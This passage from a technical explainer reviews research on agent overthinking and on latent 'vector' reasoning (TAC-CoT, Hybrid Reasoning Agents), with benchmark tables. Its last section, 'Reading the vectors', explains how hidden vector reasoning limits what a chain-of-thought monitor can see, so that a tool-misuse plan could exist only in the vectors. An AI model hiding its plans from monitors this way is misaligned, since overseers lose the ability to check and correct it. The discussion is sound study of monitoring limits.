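Models can also reason when they should call a tool instead. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define overthinking in agents as relying on internal reasoning without seeking or using feedback from the environment. They collected 3,908 trajectories from 19 models on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the repair had worked.

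Agents got high overthinking scores if they planned at length without acting, wrote several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, or gave up because they predicted failure. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, though the paper describes it as nearly three. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a repair rate 7.9 percentage points lower. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because smaller models scored higher and would probably have repaired less software anyway, and an agent that gives up early gets a high score and almost certainly fails.

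In contrast, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a slightly lower overthinking score at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8). The interface mattered far more. When o1 could make structured function calls instead of writing its actions as ordinary text, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its repair rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of the apparent fault in reasoning therefore came from a poor interface between the model and its tools.

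Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking made an agent worse. One agent got a calculation wrong in its reasoning and never ran code for it, whereas the version without thinking did. Another decided that it couldn't access a document and never tried to open it. A third based its search query on a strong guess, so it looked for support for the guess instead of the answer.

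*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests that this is most likely when a model has to predict what will happen next. Turning on thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on what its context showed from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate on what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions. The paper hypothesizes that a longer prediction gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. An agent with tools can often take one step and read the result instead of predicting it.

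### Tokens, seconds and context

Written reasoning also takes time, because the model runs its whole network once for every token it writes. In the earlier example, the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token call. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 8 seconds and the call takes 1. Over 20 calls, the user waits 160 seconds for reasoning and 20 for the calls, plus however long the tools take. The 800-token results add less delay than writing 800 tokens would, because the network can read many tokens in parallel. If the software keeps the reasoning, the reasoning also takes up space in the context.

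In Cuadron and colleagues' experiments, several short attempts were better value than one long one. High-effort o1 cost $1,400 and made 29.1% of the repairs, while low-effort o1 cost $400 and made 21.0%. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score gave 27.3% for $800, and three attempts gave 30.3% for $1,200.

### TAC-CoT: three vectors before each call

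A tool call has to be text because outside software must read it, but the reasoning before it doesn't have to be. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) replaces that reasoning with vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network.

Normally, a network's last layer produces a vector called the hidden state, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. TAC-CoT skips the choice of a token. A small learned layer transforms the hidden state, and the result becomes the network's next input. The loop works like this:

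1. The model produces three vectors in a row.
2. It compares its scores for starting a tool call and for starting an answer.
3. If the tool call scores higher, the model writes the call as text. The software runs it and adds the observation, and the loop returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise, the model writes its answer.

With c for a vector, a successful run on the Finnish film question would look like this:

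(c1, c2, c3, a1, o1, c4, c5, c6, a2, o2, c7, c8, c9, answer)

The vectors c4 to c6 would have to encode the thought that a documentary is a film. Harder questions get more vectors because they take more rounds.

To train the model, Do and colleagues start from trajectories with written reasoning and split each stretch of it into three chunks. A temporary decoder tries to reconstruct each chunk R from the matching vector c, and the training lowers this loss:

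L = −Σ_i Σ_t log q(R_{i,t} | c_{i,t})

Here i indexes the stretches of reasoning, t indexes the chunks, and q is the probability the decoder assigns to the original text. The model also learns to write the calls and answers in the usual way. Another term pulls the model's hidden states just before the answer towards those it has after reading the full written reasoning.

The table compares TAC-CoT with agents that use the same tools and training trajectories but write out their reasoning. A pass is one run of the network.

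| Model | Task | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, vectors | Passes, written | Passes, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mathematics | 48.4 | 53.9 | 104 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Search questions | 42.4 | 45.8 | 283 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 53.4 | 59.2 | 76 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Search questions | 51.1 | 53.1 | 245 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.5 | 74.5 | 110 | 40 |
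| Qwen3-4B | Search questions | 58.5 | 60.6 | 244 | 42 |

Accuracy rises in every row. The number of passes on search questions falls by a factor of five or six, but the measured speed-up was only 2.4 times there and 2.3 times in mathematics. Do and colleagues also report that TAC-CoT beats versions that use tools without any reasoning in words, which suggests that the vectors help. But the models are small, and the reasoning that the vectors replace is short. In mathematics, the agents that write out their reasoning need only about 100 passes per problem, and three vectors may be far too few to replace thousands of tokens.

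### Hybrid Reasoning Agents: switching between words and vectors

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, let the model decide when to use vectors and for how long. It writes text until it produces a special token that opens a stretch of vectors. It then computes each new input e from the last hidden state h:

e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2 σ(W_1 h_t)

W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Together they adjust the hidden state to resemble an embedding, the vector that represents a token in the network's input. The stretch ends when the new vector is closer in direction to the closing marker's embedding than to any other token's. The model can then write more reasoning, a tool call or an answer.

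Software can't rebuild this history from a transcript, so it has to keep the network's processed memory of the whole conversation between calls. Existing serving software didn't support this, so Zou and colleagues had to extend it.

Training takes extra steps too. A model trained only on correct embeddings accumulates errors when it continues from its own slightly inaccurate vectors. Zou and colleagues therefore run each example twice, feeding the model's own vectors back to it the second time. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the MATH500 score from 73.8 to 84.2, close to the 83.8 from ordinary fine-tuning on text. Reinforcement learning then updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. The vectors have no probabilities to adjust, so the trainer replays them unchanged, much as it does with observations.

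The abstract reports an average gain of 10.4%, which appears to be a relative improvement over text agents with matched training, not 10.4 points. The gains are mostly in web research, as these scores for the 8-billion-parameter models show:

| Benchmark | Text agent trained with ARPO | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| GAIA | 38.8 | 43.7 |
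| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.8 | 14.4 |
| WebWalker (web research) | 32.0 | 42.5 |

Zou and colleagues also report 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens, counting each vector as a token, and answers 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. A vector takes a full pass through the network, as a token does, so nearly all of the saving must come from taking fewer steps. The saving was only 6% on 560 mathematics problems, where the 14-billion-parameter text agent averaged 497 tokens and the hybrid agent averaged 284 tokens and 183 vectors.

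### Does the computation need words?

To see what the vectors contribute, Zou and colleagues tampered with them and measured accuracy on MATH500:

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Each vector replaced by the nearest token's embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Vectors blocked, so all reasoning is in text | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Vectors shuffled within each stretch | 73.2 | 76.4 |
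| Every vector replaced by the average vector | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Vectors taken from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

Substituting the average vector leaves the model room to compute but removes information specific to the problem. Accuracy falls by about 30 points, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the vectors' benefit. But this drop overstates the benefit, because the model does much better with no vectors than with wrong ones. Blocking the vectors lowers accuracy by 4 to 9 points, and even that may be partly because the model trained with them.

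Together with TAC-CoT's results, this suggests that intermediate computation can help even when it isn't in words. However, both systems learned to reason by imitating text. In training, TAC-CoT's vectors have to encode written reasoning well enough for a decoder to reconstruct it, and the hybrid agent's vectors have to resemble the embeddings of written tokens.

### Reading the vectors

Written reasoning lets a developer see why the model chose its second search for the Finnish film, and lets a monitor flag a plan before the call runs. Under TAC-CoT, both see only the call. After training, Do and colleagues discard the decoder that could have turned the vectors back into text.

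Hybrid Reasoning Agents restores some of this. For each vector, the developer looks up the token with the nearest embedding, which gives a rough text of the hidden reasoning. In the second row of the table above, the model had to continue from those tokens instead of its own vectors and lost only 1 to 2 points, which is good evidence that the text keeps most of what the model uses on these problems. It might keep less on other tasks or after longer training, since the reinforcement learning reward has no term for keeping the vectors readable. Producing the text also requires access to the model's internals, which Zou and colleagues present as an advantage for companies that want to hide their models' reasoning from customers.

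They also tested what a monitor can learn from the visible text alone. GPT-4o mini read the hybrid agent's text, which was about half as long as the text agent's, and judged whether the answer to a mathematics problem was right. On MATH500, it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 84% of the time for the smaller hybrid agent and 77% for the matching text agent. For the larger agents, the figures were 86% and 82%. The shorter text was therefore enough for spotting wrong answers. A plan to misuse a tool is harder to detect, because the visible steps could all be correct while the only sign of the plan was in the vectors.
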